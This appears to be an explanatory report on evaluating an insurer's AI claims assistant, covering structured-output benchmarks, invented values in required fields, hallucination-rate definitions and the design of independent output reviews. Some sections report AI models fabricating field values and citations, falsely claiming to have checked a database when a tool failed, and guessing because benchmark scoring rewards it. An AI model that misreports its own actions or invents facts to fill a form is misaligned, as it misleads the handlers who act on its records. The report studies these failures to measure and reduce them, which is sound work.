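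Several of the benchmark's metrics measure structure. Path recall is the share of expected fields that appear in the output. Structure coverage also penalizes unexpected fields. Type safety is the share of values with the right type, such as a number where the schema requires a number. The insurer's $42,000 record would score 100% on all of them.

Value accuracy is the share of expected fields whose value exactly matches the reference. Excluding the free-text summary, the $42,000 record has five of six values right, or 83%. A record counts as perfect only if every value matches, so this one isn't perfect.

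A newer version, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, covered 29 models by July 2026. These are some of the strongest:

| Model | Fits the schema | Value accuracy | Perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 79.5% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3% | 78.7% | 42.4% |

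About a fifth of the values were wrong under exact matching, even though nearly all the outputs fitted the schema. That rate may not apply to the insurer's fields, partly because exact matching gives no credit for "United States" when the reference is "American", or for "First of December" when it is "December 1st". All five models score about 87% or 88% on the same leaderboard's softer measure, which gives partial credit for shared words. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The company that runs the leaderboard ranks its own model on it, in eighth place.

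Some of the errors are real, though. In one meeting the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". Accuracy also varies widely with the source material. The best value accuracy on the leaderboard was 84.5% for Wikipedia text, 67.2% for scanned documents and 23.7% for meetings. The overall scores mostly reflect accuracy on Wikipedia text, because its passages carry about 93% of the weight in Singh and colleagues' version. For an insurer that works with scanned letters, the figure for scanned documents is more relevant than the overall score.

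### When a required field has no honest answer

The insurer's schema requires the injury field to be true or false. Many claim files don't mention injuries, so the correct value for them is "unknown", which the schema doesn't allow.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured what models do in this position. One test gave thirteen models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asked them to describe how people were reacting. Any description of the replies was therefore invented. The models answered in ordinary prose, in JSON where every field allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option.

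The percentages below show how often each model invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect was clearest in GPT-5.5, which was almost always honest in prose but invented a value in all 40 trials when the only change was a required field. Explicitly telling it not to infer sentiment made no difference, though Usman tested this in only ten trials. Haiku invented nothing in the strictest format because it refused to fill in the form every time. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

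Those refusals broke the schema, so an automatic check would count them as errors. A system that retries until it gets a valid record would discard an honest refusal and keep the first made-up record that fits the schema, which would raise its validity rate.

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of field. Usman's other test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field was free text and it could write that no quote was available. The three Claude models invented nothing in this test, including Sonnet, which had readily invented reactions to the post. When the transcript was included, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly. A model's results on one kind of form are therefore a poor predictor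 of its results on another, so the insurer has to test the forms it uses.

The easiest remedy is to add "not stated" to the injury field and to the list of causes. The equivalent change removed the problem for GPT-5.5, but it isn't reliable for smaller models. Usman slightly overstates the case in writing that all nine open models ignored the option, since one model's invention rate fell from 100% to 60%. But in a further test with constrained decoding, five open models had the option of "insufficient evidence" for the overall mood, and none chose it in 200 trials.

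Some systems explicitly instruct models to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models that can't find a required value from a fixed list to use the schema's default, or the first value on the list if there is no default. If an insurer copied that rule, and its schema had no default and listed "storm" first, the model would record every loss with no identifiable cause as storm damage.

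To measure the problem, the insurer needs test files that it knows lack some answers. It could score them as *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) does, counting a value as a hallucination where the reference is blank and a missing value as an omission where the reference has one. An unrelated benchmark for company documents, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), gives a model credit for correctly leaving a field blank. The test set should also include files where the answer is present, or an assistant that always writes "not stated" would score very well.

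### Do constraints make the content worse?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a model to answer in a set format makes its answers worse. The dispute began in 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Researchers have since run experiments to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

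*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, comparing free-form answers with answers in four formats. For the six open models, just asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Two recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost no accuracy on average and did slightly better in JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the provider enforced other formats.

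Verma found nearly the reverse on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had little effect or helped, while enforcing it lowered one model's score by 1.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 25.3 points. This is good evidence that enforcing JSON can hurt a particular model's performance, but weak evidence about models in general, because Verma tested only three models on one task.

The best argument that masking is harmless is a short proof by Nguyen and colleagues. If the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed and the schema permits the correct answer, masking can't lower the probability of that answer, because it removes only forbidden tokens and scales up the others. For example, a model might write the correct record 60% of the time, a valid but wrong one 20% of the time and an invalid one 20% of the time. If masking shares out the invalid 20% in proportion, the result is 75% correct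 and 25% valid but wrong.

Their experiments on open models of up to 32 billion parameters agree with the proof. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat free generation. The biggest gains, up to 17.4 points, came from schemas that ruled out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names.

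Much of the disagreement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't extract it from the required format. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from malformed output and give credit if it is right. The two rules judge masking differently when the model was about to write the amount as 4,200, with a comma. Under the strict rule, the free version is wrong anyway, so masking does no harm. Under the lenient rule, the free version is right, and masking makes it wrong by turning it into $4. Which rule suits the insurer depends on what it does with malformed records. If a person reads and corrects them, the lenient comparison is the fair one.

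The proof also doesn't cover reasoning that happens inside the constrained output. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a schema determines where the output stops as well as which tokens it may contain, so a model may lose the tokens it would have used to work through the problem.

Some of the losses are large. Ray had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with and without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under enforcement. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Nguyen and colleagues' argument implies that masking alone shouldn't cause this, so something else probably changed. For example, the decoding software may have imposed an order or spacing that the prompt had left open. Large models can lose accuracy too. *Token-Oriented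 Object Notation vs JSON* reports that under constraints, first-attempt accuracy fell from 92.5% to 35.0% for Hermes 4, which has 405 billion parameters, but rose from 0% to 75% for another model.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 workplace emails, such as sick notes and equipment requests, which are closer to the insurer's work than mathematics is. The right prompting strategy ensured valid structure for the weaker models but increased the number of wrong values.

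There is little evidence that enforcing a schema harms strong models when they copy facts out of documents. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Oddly, enforcement made GPT-5.4's outputs fit the schema less often, 80.8% of the time instead of 86.9%, which may be partly because they had capped output length. A test of three models on 115 transcripts can't rule out a modest effect, but a collapse like the one in Ray's calendar test looks unlikely for a current model from a major provider.

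When a field requires reasoning, such as adding up five invoices, the insurer can let the model reason in plain text and apply the schema only to the final record. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. In Ray's small trial with four small models, the same approach raised the share of correct answers from 26.8% to 40.7%, and every output was still valid.

The insurer can test whether the constraint makes its own assistant less accurate. It runs the same 500 files with and without the constraint, keeps everything else the same, and compares both sets of records with reference labels. This takes an afternoon of computing and somewhat more of a senior handler's time. If 12 records are right only without the constraint and 9 only with it, the test shows no clear harm. If the numbers are 60 and 9, the constraint is causing errors in records that would otherwise be right,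 and the schema check will pass all of those records.

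## How is a hallucination rate defined and calculated?

The summary with the invented plumber fits the schema, so the insurer needs another way to count invented statements. The usual measure is a hallucination rate, but two evaluators can report very different rates for the same outputs because they may disagree about which statements are hallucinations or divide by different totals.

### Four kinds of hallucination

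The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or a supplied source, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world. If a source file dates a burst pipe to 3 March and the summary dates it to 5 March, that is a faithfulness hallucination. If the summary adds that the town had its coldest March night on record, but weather records show the night was mild, that is a factuality hallucination.

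*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3's response when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the prompt shows that there is one.

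A reference is invented if, for example, the summary cites an engineer's report of 9 March and the file has no such report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate failure, because a model can fabricate a citation for a claim that happens to be true. Invented references are also easier to check for, because software can test whether a web address exists. But a real report about a different house would pass that check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a wrong detail in a reference as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.

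An assistant can also make false reports about its own actions. It might write "I checked the policy database and the policy was in force" when the database never responded. The policy may well have been in force, in which case checking the policy's status wouldn't reveal the problem. An evaluator needs a log of what the system did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such cases separately, as deception. In one test, OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools or made them return errors. Its older model o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time, and GPT-5-thinking 11%. Every task in that test had a broken tool, so neither figure measures how often the models deceive in ordinary use.

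### One answer, two verdicts

A statement can be a hallucination under one definition and not under another. The insurer's summary might say that the temperature fell below freezing on the night of the burst, which weather records confirm but nothing in the file mentions. The summary might also repeat a mistake about the kitchen's age from the owner's letter, in which case the file supports the statement but the statement is false.

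| Statement in the summary | False about the world? | Unsupported by the file? |
|---|---|---|
| "The temperature fell below freezing that night." | No | Yes |
| "The kitchen was two years old." (The letter has this, but the kitchen was twelve years old.) | Yes | No |
| "A plumber confirmed the burst pipe." | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who counts false statements finds two hallucinations here, and so does one who counts unsupported statements, but they aren't the same two.

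Some researchers use definitions that count even true statements as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) describes a theoretical framework in which a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition is convenient for proving theorems about models that write without a prompt. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a hallucination whenever a model answers a question it should have declined. One of its tests has 100 questions with no supporting context, so every answer counts as a hallucination, including correct answers from memory.

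For the insurer, it is better to define a hallucination as a statement the file doesn't support. The remark about the weather may be harmless, but a handler who can't find it in the file can't use it to justify a decision. The definition doesn't cover the wrong age of the kitchen, because that error came from the owner, and finding it is an investigator's job. The assistant can avoid repeating the mistake as fact by writing "the owner states that the kitchen was two years old".

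### Rates for questions with short answers

After deciding what counts as a hallucination, an evaluator chooses the denominator. The choice is easiest to see with short questions, where each response is correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or an abstention (a), meaning that the model declined to answer or said that it didn't know.

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 such questions, for example about the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper of the same name, compares two small models on it. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. SimpleQA has no partly correct answers, so p is zero:

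| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 22% | 24% |
| Errors per question | i / (c + p + i + a) | 26% | 75% |
| Errors per attempted question | i / (c + p + i) | 54% | 76% |
| Errors per question not answered correctly | i / (p + i + a) | 33% | 99% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | −4 | −51 |

The two models are almost equally accurate, yet o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. People use "hallucination rate" for each of the three error rates in the middle of the table, so GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate is 26%, 54% or 33% depending on who reports it.

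Every error measure favours the same model in this comparison, but that doesn't always happen. The system card also includes SimpleQA results for the full-size GPT-5-thinking (55% right, 40% wrong) and the tiny GPT-5-thinking-nano (11% right, 31% wrong). The nano model makes fewer errors per question, but when it does answer, it is wrong 74% of the time, against 42% for the full-size model. OpenAI's published hallucination rate on this benchmark is errors per question, so someone who picked the model with the lower rate would get the one whose answers are much less trustworthy.

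Errors per attempted question is the relevant rate for a handler reading a completed field, because it is the chance that the value on the screen is wrong. Errors per question is better for estimating how many wrong values reach the queue in a month.

### AA-Omniscience

The last two rows of the table come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. The team also tried each question on models from many developers to keep the set difficult. Models answer without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

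Another language model grades the responses. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Some of the grading rules are debatable. For example, a response counts as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but then suggests two names, one of them right.

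The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it can be high even for a model that is nearly always right. A model with 98 correct answers, 2 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100%.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. When the benchmark launched, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of questions correctly. The rate applies to the remaining 84%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly.

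Specialist journalists can mix up the denominators. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. The correct formula divides incorrect answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly. 88% of that remaining 46% is about 40% of all questions, which fits the model's reported index of 13.

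The Omniscience Index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for an abstention or a partly correct answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

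In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which renames the index "Net Score" and drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model got worse. The difficulty of the questions also limits what the insurer can learn from any of the scores, because a model that invents answers about obscure case law may still reliably copy a date from a claim form.

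### From claims to whole responses

A summary contains several statements, or claims, so an evaluator can calculate two rates:

- errors per claim = false claims / all claims
- errors per response = responses with at least one false claim / all responses

The first rate depends on how the evaluator splits the text into claims. "A pipe burst on 5 March and flooded the kitchen" might be one claim or three (the pipe, the date and the kitchen). If only the date is wrong, the error rate for that sentence is 100% with one claim or 33% with three.

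The share of responses that contain at least one false claim is usually higher than the share of claims that are false, because each additional claim in a response is another chance for an error. If each claim has probability p of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 8 claims and a 1% error rate, that is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%.

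Errors tend to cluster. If the assistant misreads a badly scanned letter, it may get the date, the amount and the cause all wrong, while the summaries of clearly typed files contain no errors. In the earlier review of 100 records, the 8 false statements fell in 6 records. The response rate would have been 1% if all 8 had fallen in one record and 8% if they had fallen in 8 different records, but the claim rate would have been 1% in both cases.

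OpenAI published both kinds of rate for GPT-5 and its predecessors, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. A language model with web access graded the claims and agreed with human reviewers on 75% of them. OpenAI's chart also gives the number of correct claims per response. GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response, which were 95.5% of its claims, so it made about 7.5 claims in all. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.955^7.5, or 29%, of responses would contain at least one incorrect claim.

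| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major error, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured figures are between a third and a sixth of the predicted ones. Clustering probably explains part of the gap. Another part arises because OpenAI's claim rate includes minor errors, while its response rate counts only major ones. Variation in the number of claims per response also lowers the figure slightly. If half of GPT-5-thinking's responses had 1 claim and half had 14, the prediction would drop from 29% to 26%. The chart doesn't show how much each cause contributes, so readers can't use it to convert one rate into the other.

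The choice of rate also changes how large an improvement looks. Compared with o3, GPT-5-thinking had 65% fewer errors per claim and 78% fewer responses with a major error. Both figures are correct, but a company has an incentive to quote the larger one to customers. The insurer should count both rates directly from the same sample of summaries, using the same definition of an error.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

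Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for why models guess. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

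This part matters little for the insurer, whose assistant should take its facts from the file. The second part matters more because it applies to any system tuned or selected by its score. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has no chance. Under this scoring, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess could be right. Developers who choose among versions of a model by accuracy will tend to choose the ones that guess.

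Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability q then earns q − (1 − q)L on average by answering, which is positive only when q is greater than t = L / (1 + L). Since L = t / (1 − t), an evaluator who wants answers only above 90% confidence should set a penalty of 9 points. The Omniscience Index has a penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told models that a wrong answer would lose 100 points, so answering is worthwhile only above 99%.

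*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring can discourage a useful fix. In an experiment on SimpleQA, the researchers had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same change raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. The other three models also lost accuracy but scored higher with the penalty.

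In a rerun of the comparison between the two small models, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose by 55.9 points to 76.7%.

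### Objections to the argument

The arithmetic about scores is hard to dispute, but how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from this incentive is less clear. Naboulsi used 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research to test a related idea, that training rewards answers which merely look well sourced. The study compared models before and after post-training, the stage following pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the pretrained ones.

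Those results fit the incentive explanation, but Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the rest, since a model that has learned to do what users ask will try to supply citations on request. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", because proving it would require changing the reward during training.

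*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the training reward, though not for citations, by giving models credit for answering "I don't know." Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that rewards can control guessing, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores caused the guessing.

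Even perfect benchmarks might not be enough, because a company could still train its models to bluff through human feedback. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their preferences inherit the bias.

Stating the penalty also has problems. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to normal use. A stated penalty can reveal overconfidence, but it evidently doesn't remove it. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models in their experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

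Sources also disagree about where guessing is harmful. Kalai and colleagues would add penalties to mainstream tests, including SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can repair software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the benchmark's launch announcement, takes a narrower view: models should never make up facts, but attempts that might fail are useful in work such as coding. The narrower view seems right where a test that is reliable and easy to run can catch the failures. A wrong repair does little harm if it fails its tests, but a wrong date of loss is harder to catch because it looks like any other date.

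The insurer can create the same incentive by accident. If it compares two versions of its assistant by the share of fields each gets right, the version that guesses when a file lacks the information will usually score higher.

### Abstentions and omissions

A system can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions, so *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both the share of questions a model answers and the risk of error in those answers.

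For longer text, the number of correct claims can also help show whether a model reduced its errors by saying less. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 and only slightly fewer correct claims per response (7.2 against 7.7), so its improvement didn't come mainly from saying less. GPT-5-main had a lower error rate than GPT-4o but made about 13% fewer correct claims (5.9 against 6.8). The insurer still needs a measure of completeness to find out whether the missing information mattered.

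It also matters whether an abstention was justified. Suppose the insurer has added "not stated" to the injury field and tests two sets of instructions on the same 1,000 files. In 600 of them the file shows whether anyone was hurt, and in the other 400 it doesn't. The second set of instructions tells the assistant to be more careful:

| Result | First instructions | Careful instructions |
|---|---|---|
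| File has the answer: correct | 570 | 450 |
| File has the answer: wrong | 20 | 5 |
| File has the answer: "not stated" | 10 | 145 |
| File has no answer: invented | 100 | 10 |
| File has no answer: "not stated" | 300 | 390 |

The careful instructions cut wrong and invented values from 12% of files to 1.5%. With them, however, the assistant fails to give 24% of the available answers, up from 1.7%. Accuracy on the 600 files with an answer falls from 95% to 75%, so an insurer judging by accuracy alone would keep the first instructions.

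Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what handlers do with a record marked "not stated". If they look in the file each time, the careful instructions create 225 extra look-ups and prevent 105 errors. At five minutes per look-up, preventing each error takes about 11 minutes of a handler's time, which is justified if the error would have hidden an injury. If handlers leave the field as it is, 135 more records will lack an answer that is in the file.

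## How does independent review of outputs work?

Measuring hallucination and omission rates requires someone to judge whether a file supports a statement, or contains a fact that the summary left out. An output review collects those judgements, and its result depends heavily on which outputs the reviewers see and how strictly they judge them.

### From sample to report

Suppose the insurer wants to know how many of a month's 50,000 records are faulty. It has software pick 400 at random, so that every record is equally likely to be chosen. Reviewing the first 400 of the month would be easier, but it would miss a fault that began with a software update on the 20th.

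Next, the insurer hides where each record came from. If it is comparing two versions of the assistant, it removes the version labels, puts all the records in the same layout and shuffles them, so a reviewer who likes the new version can't judge it more leniently. It should also hide any flags from automatic checks, because reviewers will probably look harder at flagged records. This blinding is imperfect because a regular reviewer may learn to recognise a version by the phrases it often uses.

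The reviewers mark each record against a rubric, a written standard that defines what counts as a fault and how severe it is. The insurer's rubric might grade faults by what would happen if a handler acted on them:

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fault | |
| 1 | Wouldn't change any decision | The summary calls the kitchen "large", and the file doesn't |
| 2 | Would cause delay or extra work | The summary attributes an invoice to the wrong builder |
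| 3 | Could lead to a wrong payment or refusal | The summary omits the ten empty weeks |

Someone who knows the work has to write these levels. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of a colonoscopy report. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but leaving out the number of polyps could make the whole summary useless to a doctor. Evaluators often skip this step. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a survey of 30 medical summarisation studies, only one of which analysed the harm errors could do to patients.

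Two people mark each record without seeing each other's marks. When they disagree, a senior handler goes back to the file, decides, and writes down the reason, a step called adjudication. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the rubric is probably unclear, and the insurer should rewrite it and have the affected records marked again.

The final report should give the period, the sampling method, the rubric, the number of faults at each severity, both reviewers' original marks and the number of records nobody could judge. "12 of 400 records were faulty, 5 of them at level 3" is much more useful than "97% accurate".

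### Random samples and flagged records

If 97% of records are sound, reviewers of a random sample spend most of their time on records with nothing wrong. The insurer could have them read only records that an automatic check or a handler has flagged. This approach finds more faults per hour and gives the developers plenty of examples to work on, but it is a bad way to estimate the fault rate.

Suppose a tenth of the month's records are flagged, and 20% of those are faulty, compared with 1.1% of the rest. Reviewing only the flagged records would suggest a fault rate of 20%, but the true rate across all records is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1.1% = 2.99%.

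The insurer can still review extra flagged records if it reweights the results, so that each reviewed record counts for the number of records it represents. Suppose the reviewers read 200 flagged records and 1,000 others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the month | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Records reviewed | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Faulty records found | 40 | 11 | 51 |
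| Records that each reviewed record represents | 25 | 45 | |
| Estimated faulty records in the month | 1,000 | 495 | 1,495 |

Dividing 51 by 1,200 gives 4.25%, which is too high because flagged records make up a sixth of the sample but only a tenth of the month's records. Dividing 1,495 by 50,000 gives the right answer, 2.99%.

The reviewers also learn that about a third of the faulty records have no flag, so the flags have a sensitivity of about 67%. This estimate has a wide margin of error because it is based on only 11 faults, but the reviewers could not have made it from flagged records alone.

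The fault rate among flagged records is also an unreliable way to track the assistant over time, because it changes when the check changes. Suppose the insurer tunes its check to raise fewer false alarms, and the check now flags 2,000 records, of which 900 are faulty. The rate rises from 20% to 45%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

### Agreement when faults are rare

At a true rate of 3%, a random sample of 400 records should contain about 12 faulty ones. Suppose two reviewers mark such a sample:

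| | B marks faulty | B marks sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks faulty | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A marks sound | 8 | 376 | 384 |
| Total | 16 | 384 | 400 |

They agree on 384 records, or 96%. That sounds excellent, but two people who mark nearly everything as sound will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

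Each reviewer marks 4% of the records faulty. If both marked records at random at that rate, they would agree on "faulty" for 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of records and on "sound" for 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so chance agreement is 92.32%. The reviewers' observed agreement is 96%, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these reviewers are slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

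Kappa is low because faults are rare, which means reviewers would agree on most records by chance. Only 7.68 percentage points are left for agreement beyond chance, and the 16 disagreements account for 4 of them. If half the records had been faulty, the same 16 disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.92.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note, repeated mistakes made by an interpreter. Two raters agreed on 39 of 40 decisions (97.5%) and settled the other by discussion. The scribes had repeated the mistake in 23 of the 40 cases, and kappa works out at about 0.95. Raw agreement is barely higher than the insurer's 96%, but kappa is twice as high, mainly because faults were common.

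The insurer's kappa of 0.48 still reflects real disagreement between reviewers. When one reviewer marks a record faulty, the other agrees only half the time. The report should include that agreement rate alongside kappa because it is easier to understand.

The fault rate also depends on how the insurer treats disagreements between the reviewers. Either reviewer alone would have reported 4%. Counting only the records that both marked faulty gives 2%, and counting those that at least one marked faulty gives 6%. The senior handler reads the 16 disputed files and finds that 4 of the records are faulty. Adding the 8 that both reviewers marked faulty gives 12, or 3%.

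Adjudicating only the reviewers' disagreements can't find faults that both reviewers missed, but the insurer can estimate how many there are. Suppose both reviewers found the same 8 faults and each caught a different two of the four disputed ones, so each found 10 of the 12. B found 8 of A's 10, which suggests that B catches about 80% of faults. If B's 10 are 80% of the total, the total is 12.5, so the two reviewers together missed about half a fault. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

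The method assumes that the reviewers miss things independently. Both may easily miss a sentence on page 40 of a long file, which would make the estimate too low. The senior handler can check for this by rereading a random sample of the 376 records that both reviewers passed.

### Inside reviewers and outside firms

The insurer can give the review to another team in the company or hire an outside firm. Inside reviewers know the policies, can open every file and ask colleagues about odd abbreviations. But they may answer to the executive who bought the assistant, so it helps if they report to someone else, such as the head of internal audit. An outside firm has no stake in the assistant, but it wants the insurer to hire it again and sees only what the insurer shares.

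Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an independent review of the search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website. The airline had already tested the assistant internally and fixed the problems it found. It then gave Resaro its internal test questions with the correct documents and answers. Resaro built a set of 2,800 questions. A language model pipeline generated about two-thirds of them, and the rest were the airline's own questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. Another language model compared the assistant's responses with the correct answers.

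The outside firm brought new methods and many more questions, but part of its test still relied on the airline's view of what customers ask and what the right answers are. The test questions weren't a random sample of real use. Resaro's account describes how the firm tested the assistant but gives no error rates.

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application rather than only the model inside it. The applications included an airport chatbot, a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports.

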